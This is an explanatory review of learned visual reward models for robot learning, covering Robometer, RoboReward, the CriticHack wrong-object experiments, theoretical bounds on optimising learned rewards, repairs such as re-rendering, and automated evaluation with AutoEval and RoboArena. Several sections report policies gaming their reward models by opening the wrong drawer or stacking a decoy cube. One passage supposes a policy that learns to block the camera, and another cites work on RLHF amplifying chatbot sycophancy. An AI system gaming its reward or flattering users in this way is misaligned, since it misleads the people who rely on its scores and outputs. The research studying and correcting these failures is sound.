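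The person and the models here all judged only the end of the episode, so accuracy mattered more than in SPIRAL, where the automated scores covered every step.

Using a reward model instead of a person to judge success saved little work in this experiment. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so it could have taken fewer than 100 episodes. Someone already there to reset the scene can record success or failure by pressing a key after each episode. The reward model would save substantial work only with many robots, or if the scene were reset without a person.

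### How Robometer learns from failures

Liang and colleagues made more use of real failures. Their dataset, RBM-1M, covers 21 types of robot and also includes video of people.

| Recordings | Number |
|---|---|
| Mainly expert demonstrations | 846,139 |
| Collections with failures, simulated robots | 102,202 |
| Collections with failures, real robots | 38,097 |
| People only | 37,030 |
| Matched recordings of people and robots | 35,902 |

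The first row includes RoboReward's 45,072 training examples. Even counting the RoboArena episodes among them, only about 4% of the data comes from collections that include failures by real robots, and some of the recordings in those collections are successes. Some labels are also unreliable. In one collection, a VLM produced the success labels, and the researchers used another VLM to filter out 45% of the recordings because the label was wrong, the task was impossible, or the task was already under way in the first frame.

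Like ReWiND, Robometer is trained to predict a progress of $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful recording. This rule doesn't provide a target for failed recordings. If an arm drops the cup halfway to the sink, it is unclear whether the task is 20% or 50% complete, but the recording is clearly worse than one in which the cup reaches the sink. Robometer is therefore also trained on pairs of recordings, which come from three sources.

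- Two attempts at the same task, one better than the other, such as a success and a real failure.
- A recording of the requested task and a recording of a different one. The wrong task also gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- A successful recording and a partly rewound copy, with progress targets that fall as the video runs backwards.

The two main training losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log q,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{prog}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10}y_{t,i}\,\log\hat p_{t,i}$$

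In the first loss, $q$ is the probability the model gives to the better recording of the pair. The loss is 0.11 if $q$ is 0.9, and 2.30 if the model is equally confident in the wrong recording. The second loss divides progress into ten levels. The model gives level $i$ a probability of $\hat p_{t,i}$, and $y_{t,i}$ is that level's share of the target $t/T$, which is split between the two nearest levels. A third loss trains a separate output that estimates whether the task is complete in each frame.

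Robometer scores an episode by averaging the ten progress levels, weighted by their probabilities, and uses this progress score as the reward. The comparisons affect the reward only through the shared network. Robometer processes both recordings together before comparing them. Its rankings became much less accurate when the researchers had it score each recording separately and compared the totals, as Christiano and colleagues did.

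Adding a new dataset takes little human work. Many recordings continue after the task is finished, so someone spends about two minutes looking at ten from each source to find out when the task usually ends. If the end point varies too much, the researchers use that source only for comparisons.

### Ranking good and bad attempts

To test Robometer, Liang and colleagues recorded failed, suboptimal and successful attempts on six robot set-ups at three universities, none of which appear in the training data. For each task, they compared the order of the final scores with the correct order, using Kendall's $\tau_a$:

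$$\tau_a=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random scores give about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table also shows value-order correlation (VOC) on successful recordings from the same setups.

| Model | VOC | Ranking ($\tau_a$) |
|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |
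| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If no scores are tied, a $\tau_a$ of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order. The comparison slightly disadvantages two of the rivals. Robo-Dopamine did not get the goal picture it is designed to use, and RoboReward gives only five possible scores, so it often produces ties, which earn no credit. TOPReward's VOC is also well below the 0.86 to 0.94 its designers measured on other recordings, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the recordings.

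The training losses matter more than they appear to from the VOC column. A version of Robometer trained only on progress had a $\tau_a$ of 0.29. Adding comparisons that included no real failures raised it to 0.51, and including real failures raised it to 0.64.

Robometer's direct comparisons were right for 82.5% of video pairs that differed in quality and 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks. The second figure is weak evidence that Robometer can detect wrong-object failures, because different tasks often look quite different on video, while an arm that opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one makes almost the right movement.

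### Robometer as a reward

In their main robot experiment, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train an arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. The starting policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After about 40 minutes of practice, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% for one trained with RoboReward 4B.

The reward model was also used to determine when an episode had succeeded and should end. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm moved something other than the bowl. Of the 51 successes it reported during training, 45 were false positives, while all 18 that Robometer reported were real. In a harder task, the arm had to put a corn cob in a pot and cover it with the lid. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement because it often classified corn that had landed near the pot as a success.

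The differences are large, even with only 20 trials per policy. But the researchers did not train a policy on human rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how close Robometer's rewards come to a person's. People also reset the scene after every episode.

In a separate, broader test on 100 recordings of seven tasks, Robometer detected 77% of the failures on average and accepted 70% of the successes. RoboReward 4B detected 69% and accepted 63%. If a policy succeeded in 20% of episodes and a reward had Robometer's error rates from this test, only about 43% of its rewards would go to successes. Towel folding was the hardest task, with 54% of failures detected and 56% of successes accepted. The clean record with the bowl may therefore not carry over to tasks where success is harder to see.

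Robometer was also useful for existing data. From 615 clips of a two-armed robot playing with objects, it selected the 100 that best matched an instruction. Policies trained on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips selected by the best competing method, partly because the competing methods' success rates were low. On a different robot arm, policies trained on a mixture of good and bad recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the better of RoboReward and a sparse reward.

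### High scores for collisions and spills

Tian and colleagues tested whether reward models agree with people about how well a robot did a task, using RoboArena recordings that people had scored from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts at the same task that had different human scores, they checked whether the model ranked them in the same order as people had. Random guessing would match half the time. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL with GPT-5.

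On pick-and-place tasks, the three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement was between 60% and about 65% for turning objects and pouring, and between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The models were least reliable on the tasks that are also hardest to score with sensors or code.

In two videos, reward models gave rising scores to robots that made mistakes. In one, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models increased. In the other, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Both robots were getting closer to the end of the task, and a model trained on the progress of successful demonstrations learns to reward that.

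Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues calculated the totals. They summed a model's scores over all frames, so a long, slow attempt can score higher than a quick success. They also did not test RoboReward or Robometer, which were trained on more kinds of failure.

One objection is that cameras can't measure force or touch, so no amount of failure data would be enough. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these episodes accurately without such measurements. That is a good answer when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but a weaker one when a grasp is about to slip. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss such problems until they become visible.

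### Artificial failures compared with real ones

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need many more recordings of real failures. As a first test, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the VLM. Written descriptions of common mistakes made little difference. Adding videos of those mistakes improved GVL's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, but did not help with tool use.

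The researchers then added a score for every moment of the failed attempt. To get these scores, they had GVL score two attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the attempts as people had. With these examples, agreement improved by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the tasks in the test, for which people had already written comments and compared attempts. The gain therefore shows that human feedback helps on a known task. Failure videos from other tasks might help less.

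Lee and colleagues measured the effect of artificial failures more directly by removing them from the training data of their 4B model. The first row below shows results for the VLM before any training on robot data.

| Training data | Error, all groups | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
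| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without artificial failures, training made the model worse overall than the VLM it started from. The training data did include real failures from RoboArena, but these came from one type of robot and were not enough to offset the many successes on other robots. Adding artificial failures improved the result from 1.450 to 0.845, partly because most of the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made with the same software as the ones added to training. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, adding artificial failures made no measurable difference.

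Robometer's results support the use of artificial failures more strongly, because its ranking test uses real attempts. Removing rewound videos lowered $\tau_a$ from 0.64 to 0.48, more than removing any other source of pairs. Removing the comparisons between better and worse attempts lowered it to 0.59. Any recording in the dataset can be rewound, but few are real failures, so the difference between these drops partly reflects how much of each kind of data there was.

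Artificial failures seem to work well for teaching a model that the instruction matters and that progress can be lost. There is little evidence that they teach it to recognise a collision or a spill, since none of the methods for making them produces either. Simulators can produce both, and they supplied most of the failures in RBM-1M, but Tian and colleagues warn that contact and rare accidents in simulation still differ from real ones.

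New policies fail often, so laboratories could collect real failures with little effort by keeping the recordings. Robometer can learn from a failed attempt without a label for how much of the task the robot completed. The attempt still has to be identified as a failure, and if a VLM does this, its mistakes enter the training data.

### Results from late 2026

General-purpose models have since caught up with RoboReward on its own benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra's error is 0.55 and RoboReward's is 0.665. The reward model that Leng and colleagues fine-tuned at NVIDIA had an even lower error, 0.400. Training on robot data therefore still gives an advantage, though a specialised model can lose its lead within a year.

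Small differences between papers are hard to interpret. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports errors on the RoboArena episodes of 1.089 for RoboReward 4B and 0.996 for the 8B model, while Lee and colleagues had measured 0.806 and 0.768. A difference in prompts or in the number of video frames may explain the discrepancy, which is about as large as the gap between RoboReward and NVIDIA's model.

Without training on comparisons, *Grana* (2026) reached a $\tau_a$ of 0.688 on Robometer's ranking test, slightly above the 0.655 in an early version of the Robometer paper. The researchers first trained a VLM on detailed progress labels from other data, then on progress in RBM-1M. Without the first step, it reached 0.529, far above the 0.29 that Liang and colleagues got by training on progress alone. Comparisons may therefore be less necessary than their experiment suggested, provided the progress labels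 are good enough.

*RoboValue* (2026) tested Robometer and RoboReward on unfamiliar robots and in unfamiliar surroundings. Robometer had the higher VOC on unfamiliar robots (0.87 against 0.79), while RoboReward's was slightly higher in unfamiliar surroundings (0.84 against 0.81).

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods and concluded that a reward may not track whether the robot did the task, even if it agrees with the order of a demonstration or improves the policy.

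## What happens when a policy is trained against a visual critic

Training on a reward model's scores changes what the robot does, so the model soon scores episodes unlike those researchers tested it on. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what a good test result still guarantees after this change.

### What a low test error guarantees

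Fluri and colleagues compare a learned reward $\hat R$ with the true reward $R$ on test data $D$, which consists of situations $s$ and actions $a$. The test error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{\lvert\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\rvert}{\text{range}(R)}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

They measure the resulting policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If the data covers every combination of situation and action, a small enough test error keeps the regret below any limit $L$ the designer chooses. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives an error that is small enough:

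$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and $\min D$ is the rarest combination's share of the data. Since $(1-\gamma)\,\text{range}(J)$ can't exceed $\text{range}(R)$, this threshold is at most about $0.7\,L\min D$. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and the designer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. RoboReward 8B's error on its own benchmark was 0.665 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.17 of the range.

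However small the limit $\varepsilon$ on a reward model's average error, some test data allows a model to meet that limit and still produce a very bad policy. This is possible whenever the bad policy's behaviour makes up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. Suppose the arm blocks the camera in one of every 1,000 test images. A reward model could score all the other images correctly, give these the maximum reward, and have an average error of at most 0.001. The policy that maximises its reward could then be one that always blocks the camera. Penalising the policy for departing from its starting behaviour, a common precaution, doesn't rule this out.

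Choosing better test data may not help either. If ten bad policies share no combination of situation and action, the combinations from at least one of them make up a tenth or less of any dataset, so no test data is safe when the allowed error is 0.1.

These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can have a disastrous best policy, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Fluri expects neural networks to do better than the worst case. Measuring how much better requires experiments that train a policy on the scores.

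### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained policies on frozen reward models. To see what the policies had learned, they used the simulator's internal state to sort every episode into one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Drawer task | Stacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Middle drawer open at least 54 mm | Bright red cube on the wooden block |
| Wrong-object failure | Task fails, and the upper drawer opens over 20 mm further | Task fails, and a decoy cube is on the block |
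| Other failure | Any other failed episode | No cube on the block |

Liang and colleagues had already found in their bowl experiment that RoboReward could reward a policy for handling the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but RoboReward 4B gave 4 and the 8B model gave 5. Luo and colleagues reported that Robometer also rewards the wrong object, and that a policy can learn to handle the wrong object while its success rate rises.

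The starting policy for the drawer task succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the percentage-point change in each rate after training.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published method for robot practice | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

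Robometer's published method combines its progress score with a small penalty per step, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, that rule would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because wrong-object failures rose in all eight policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's success probability from this starting point. These failures also rose with a different starting policy and drawer layout, though by only 3.8 points. The contrast with the simulator's reward held when the researchers changed the threshold from 20 mm to anywhere between 5 and 40 mm.

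The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each type of policy.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. The two trained policies' wrong-object rates differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the gap is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The experiment shows that the fault carries over from simulation, where all the training took place, to hardware. It doesn't test training with Robometer on a physical robot.

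### How a good average hid the fault

Robometer separated successes from failures well overall on the starting policy's episodes, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, close to chance.

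The overall figure is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy's 512 test episodes contained 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so the wrong-object share of failures was $\lambda=72/424=0.17$. Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of 0.539 and from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

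Fluri and colleagues trace bad policies to behaviour that is rare in the test data, but here the behaviour was common and the average error still hid it. In these 512 episodes, a model with RoboReward's average benchmark error of about 0.17 could give every wrong-object failure the highest score if it scored everything else perfectly.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names by rescoring stored episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to 0.02 or less, so Robometer does distinguish between types of task. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top one, a mistake under the original instruction, scored 0.60. RoboReward also ranked the middle-drawer episodes higher. Luo and colleagues recommend adding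 training recordings of the same action on another object in the scene. Robots that practise several tasks, as in MT-Opt, can produce such examples without extra labelling.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which training maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$, where KL measures how much the frequencies of episodes have changed and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one episode to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$ has to be the same for every episode $\tau$, and therefore

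$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Adding up all the episodes with the same outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share:

$$p(c)\propto p_0(c)\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\bigr]$$

Robometer's scores for the starting policy's episodes averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. The table applies the formula with $\beta=1$, treating all episodes with the same outcome as having the same score.

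| Outcome | Share before | Score $r$ | $e^r$ | Share × $e^r$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.408. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more frequent, and the other failures become less frequent. Under light training (a large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average of all episodes. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more frequent even if they score lower than successes, because the many episodes in which the arm achieves nothing pull the overall average down.

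The training runs on the second drawer layout fit this account. Luo and colleagues compared episodes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among episodes that initially failed in ways other than wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 episodes changed from successes to wrong-object failures.

The formula is less reliable for the size of a change. When the researchers chose $\beta$ to match the average rise in Robometer's score over all eight runs, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a classifier the researchers had trained to recognise success, the formula predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the measured gain. The formula accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, but training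 also produces new ones.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots. Answers that agree with a user's false beliefs become more frequent after training if the reward model scores them higher on average than corrections. The paper also shows that picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect without training, which suggests that a robot using a critic to choose among candidate movements could have the same problem.

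The analysis also shows that the shift is small when the unwanted behaviour is very rare at the start. In the drawer example, light training multiplies the share of wrong-object failures by about 1.3, so a policy that starts with 1% would end with about 1.3%.

### When success falls

Harder training, with a smaller $\beta$, gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose the averages in the drawer example stay the same, but half of the wrong-object failures score 0.92 and the other half 0.30. At $\beta=1$, success still rises from 17% to 23%. At $\beta=0.1$, it falls from 17% to 13%, and wrong-object failures make up 87% of episodes. The top-scoring episodes are all wrong-object failures, so training eventually replaces even successes with them.

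Luo and colleagues observed this in a second kind of training. Like DSRL, it leaves the policy unchanged, and it learns only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into the policy. In two drawer runs with Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while Robometer's average score roughly doubled.

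The success rate would have exposed the fault in these runs, but not in the drawer runs where success rose. A laboratory that stops training as soon as success falls can therefore end up with a policy that acts on the wrong object much more often than before.

In this second kind of training, Luo and colleagues found a clear rise in wrong-object failures in only 11 of 29 settings. The rise appeared in all five drawer runs with Robometer, but in none of the six with LIV, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence.

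### Predictions made before training

The formula needs only episodes from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. They did this for three versions of the stacking task, in which two cubes, one of them a decoy, stand in fixed positions.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. Training could therefore make the policy stack the decoy more often only by making it stack the correct cube less often. Robometer also happened to give higher scores to stacks from the second position. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only when a near-red decoy was in that position in every episode.

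| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. The policies in the second and third versions reached success rates of 88% and 84%. The first two versions used the same reward model, cubes and instruction, and swapping the positions was enough to turn a useful reward into a harmful one. In the third version, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy made a single choice of position for both decoys, so training taught it to use the first position even when the decoy was near-red.

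### A check on the starting policy

Before training, a laboratory can estimate whether wrong-object failures will become more common. It records a batch of episodes with the starting policy, sorts them by outcome and scores them with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they could replace, training will probably increase their frequency.

For the drawer task, the check compares wrong-object failures with all episodes. RoboReward gave these failures an average of 0.95 and all episodes 0.79, so the check predicted that the failures would increase, and they did. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The studies are not independent, since they cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy. The policies were also small and trained for a single task, rather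 than general-purpose policies that follow many instructions.

The person running the check must know which episodes to compare. When the correct cube was in the second position, wrong-object stacks scored about 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all episodes but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Comparing them with all episodes, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common. Luo and colleagues knew to compare them with correct stacks because they had studied how the starting policy chose its cube.

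The check used between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 in one training run. In simulation, the software can label the episodes if it has access to the objects' positions. On a physical robot, a person has to watch the videos, which would take two to eight and a half hours if each lasted a minute. On the 120 videos of the starting policy on the physical arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all episodes, so the check would have given a warning there too, although the 0.59 average comes from only ten failures.

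A larger limitation is that the check can only score outcomes that somebody has defined in advance and that the starting policy sometimes produces. A policy exploiting a classifier might learn to block the camera only after thousands of episodes, and the check would miss it. The results of Fluri and colleagues apply most directly to these cases.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, gentler training only delays it. In Luo and colleagues' runs on the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had already risen at the first checkpoint and kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point. They also tried subtracting the score under an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but this made the results worse because the difference in scores ranked most wrong-object failures above successes. It is not obvious how rewriting the instruction, as Gumbsch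 and colleagues do, would reveal this fault, since their demonstrations never show the wrong object.

The repair that worked changes the images shown to Robometer. After each simulated episode, the software goes back to the eight moments those images show, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, and renders the images again. If the arm has pulled open an upper drawer that the instruction does not name, the drawer appears untouched and the arm seems to have achieved nothing.

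| Training reward | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object | Stacking: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 20% → 69% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 20% → 0% |

In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered images opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Both succeeded about equally often. Rendering the images a second time without moving objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

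A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. For these two tasks, the same simulator could measure success directly, and training on that measure did just as well. The method would be more valuable for a task like folding a towel on a cluttered table, where the objects are easy to list but success is hard to define in code. A robot that practises on hardware can't use it, because nobody can return a real scene exactly to an earlier state.

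Re-rendering would also completely hide some collisions and spills, which reward models already tend to overlook. If an arm puts the cup in the sink but knocks over a glass on the way, the software draws the glass upright again before Robometer scores the scene.

Another repair is to train a separate classifier on labelled outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained one for the drawer task on 384 labelled episodes and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. On the second drawer layout, success rose by 15.5 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the classifier did equally well without Robometer's score, and labelling reintroduces human work, or the need for a simulator, for each task.

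### Accuracy still matters

These results and the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues measured only success, which also rose in the main *CriticHack* runs. Average accuracy combines all kinds of failure, while the growth of wrong-object failures depends on how the model scores them compared with the episodes they could replace.

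Luo and colleagues compared the two measures in the runs where the robot learned to choose among noise sequences. For the drawer task with Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the average score of all episodes had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change. A test aimed at the right kind of failure can therefore be uninformative if it makes the wrong comparison.

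Accuracy may also predict success less well than the 0.83 figure suggests. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained a physical arm on three tasks and found that offline tests only loosely predicted the results. With the standard version of Robometer, success at stacking cups fell from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a human label for whether each episode succeeded. Some cups were already stacked when the episode began, and Robometer gave about 0.5 for progress before the arm had moved any of them.

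Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then adapted Robometer with five or ten extra recordings per task, mostly of failures. They compared four sources: an arm that a person had guided through mistakes, the policy's own attempts, videos of people making mistakes with their own hands, and a simulated copy of the scene. Average success over the three tasks was 40% with the standard Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm gave the best result but took the most work per recording, and the other sources came close. Twenty trials per task are too few to rank the four sources reliably, but the results suggest that a few failures from the robot's actual tasks can correct errors that remained after training on a million general recordings.

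*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that, for language models, a reward model's accuracy predicts training results much less well when researchers measure it on prompts not used in training. A robotics lab that relies on a public benchmark has a similar problem, because the benchmark contains neither the lab's tasks nor its policy's typical mistakes.

The survey by Liang and colleagues, which tested 27 reward models on 1,117 robot videos, concludes that a reward needs to be more accurate the more intensively a policy is trained on it. The best final scores were accurate enough to select and filter finished episodes. Scores for individual moments were less trustworthy because they tended to rise as an episode went on, even when the task was not advancing. None of the models signaled when the camera could not see the part of the scene that decided the outcome.

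## Automated evaluation of finished policies

A finished policy no longer changes in response to its scores, so a judge's mistake can't spread through training as it did in the drawer experiment. The mistake can still produce a wrong success rate or rank two policies in the wrong order. The risk is greatest if the judge also supplied the training reward. Robometer, for example, would overrate the policies that had learned from its rewards to open the wrong drawer.

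### An evaluation cell that runs overnight

AutoEval, built by Zhou and colleagues, tests policies on real robot arms 24 hours a day. Researchers submit a policy through a website, and the software runs each attempt for a fixed number of steps. Three components replace the person who would normally stand beside the robot.

A success classifier judges the final camera image. To train it, an operator moves the arm by remote control and saves about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes less than ten minutes. The classifier is a small VLM fine-tuned on these images to answer one question, such as whether the drawer is open. Researchers use it only once it is more than 95% accurate. If it falls short, they collect images that it misjudged and train it again.

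A reset policy then puts the objects back. An operator demonstrates 50 to 100 resets, starting from where both successful and failed attempts ended, and the researchers fine-tune OpenVLA on the recordings. The reset policy also has to succeed more than 95% of the time.

To handle other common faults, the software keeps the arm inside a boundary, limits the force of its joints and restarts motors that fail. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked. If about three resets in a row fail, for example because an object has fallen off the table, the system messages a person on call.

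In one 24-hour run, a cell completed about 850 episodes and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues put the human work at three minutes, compared with about 16 hours for the same episodes by hand, a saving of more than 99%. That figure excludes the one to three hours needed to set up each new task. At 2.4 minutes of human work per episode by hand, automation makes up the set-up time after 25 to 75 episodes.

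After about eight hours of continuous running, the motors of the inexpensive arm overheated and success rates began to fall, so a policy tested late in the day would have looked worse than the same policy tested early. A human evaluator might never have run the arm long enough to encounter this problem. The cells now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

### How well AutoEval agreed with people

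The researchers tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts for each combination, and compared the automated success rates with those from human evaluation. The correlation averaged 0.942 over the five tasks. They also measured ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this measure takes the largest gap in human-measured success between that policy and any other that the automated scores ranked on the wrong side of it. The average over all policies was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

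These averages hide one weak task, folding a cloth.

| Policy | Successes by AutoEval | Successes by human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Open π0 | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SuSIE | 9 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| MiniVLA | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Octo | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On one of the five tasks, AutoEval ranked Open π0 second, while people ranked it fourth. The success counts for this task give a correlation of 0.72 and an MMRV of 0.063. Agreement on the other four tasks is almost perfect, but some of them were easy to judge. When the task was to put a toy eggplant in the sink, Open π0 succeeded 47 times and the other five policies never did, so any evaluator that could detect whether the eggplant was in the sink would have reached a correlation close to 1.

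A closer check of 50 of the eggplant attempts turned up three errors. In each, the reset had failed and the classifier reported a success, presumably because the eggplant was still in the sink from the previous attempt. The classifier may have labeled the image correctly but counted a success that the policy had not achieved in that attempt.

AutoEval was much more reliable than a simulator built to look like the same scenes. Open π0 put the eggplant in the sink in 6 of 50 simulated trials, compared with 47 of 50 on the real robot, an extreme case of the reality gap. However, AutoEval's cells have fixed cameras, constant lighting and one or two tasks each, so they can't show how a policy would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

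### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) kept people as the judges and divided the evaluations among seven institutions that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator asks a central server for a comparison, and the server picks two policies at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice in writing.

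The evaluators don't know which policy is which, so they can't favour their own laboratory's. Both policies face the same scene, so it doesn't matter that laboratories have different tables and lamps. A statistical model combines the evaluators' choices into a single ranking, allowing for the difficulty of the tasks.

The evaluators' choices and written reasons include information that a success classifier misses. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one of them, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. A language model summarises the reasons in a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, with links to the videos that support each claim. The human scores are also useful for testing automated judges, as Tian and colleagues did with reward models.

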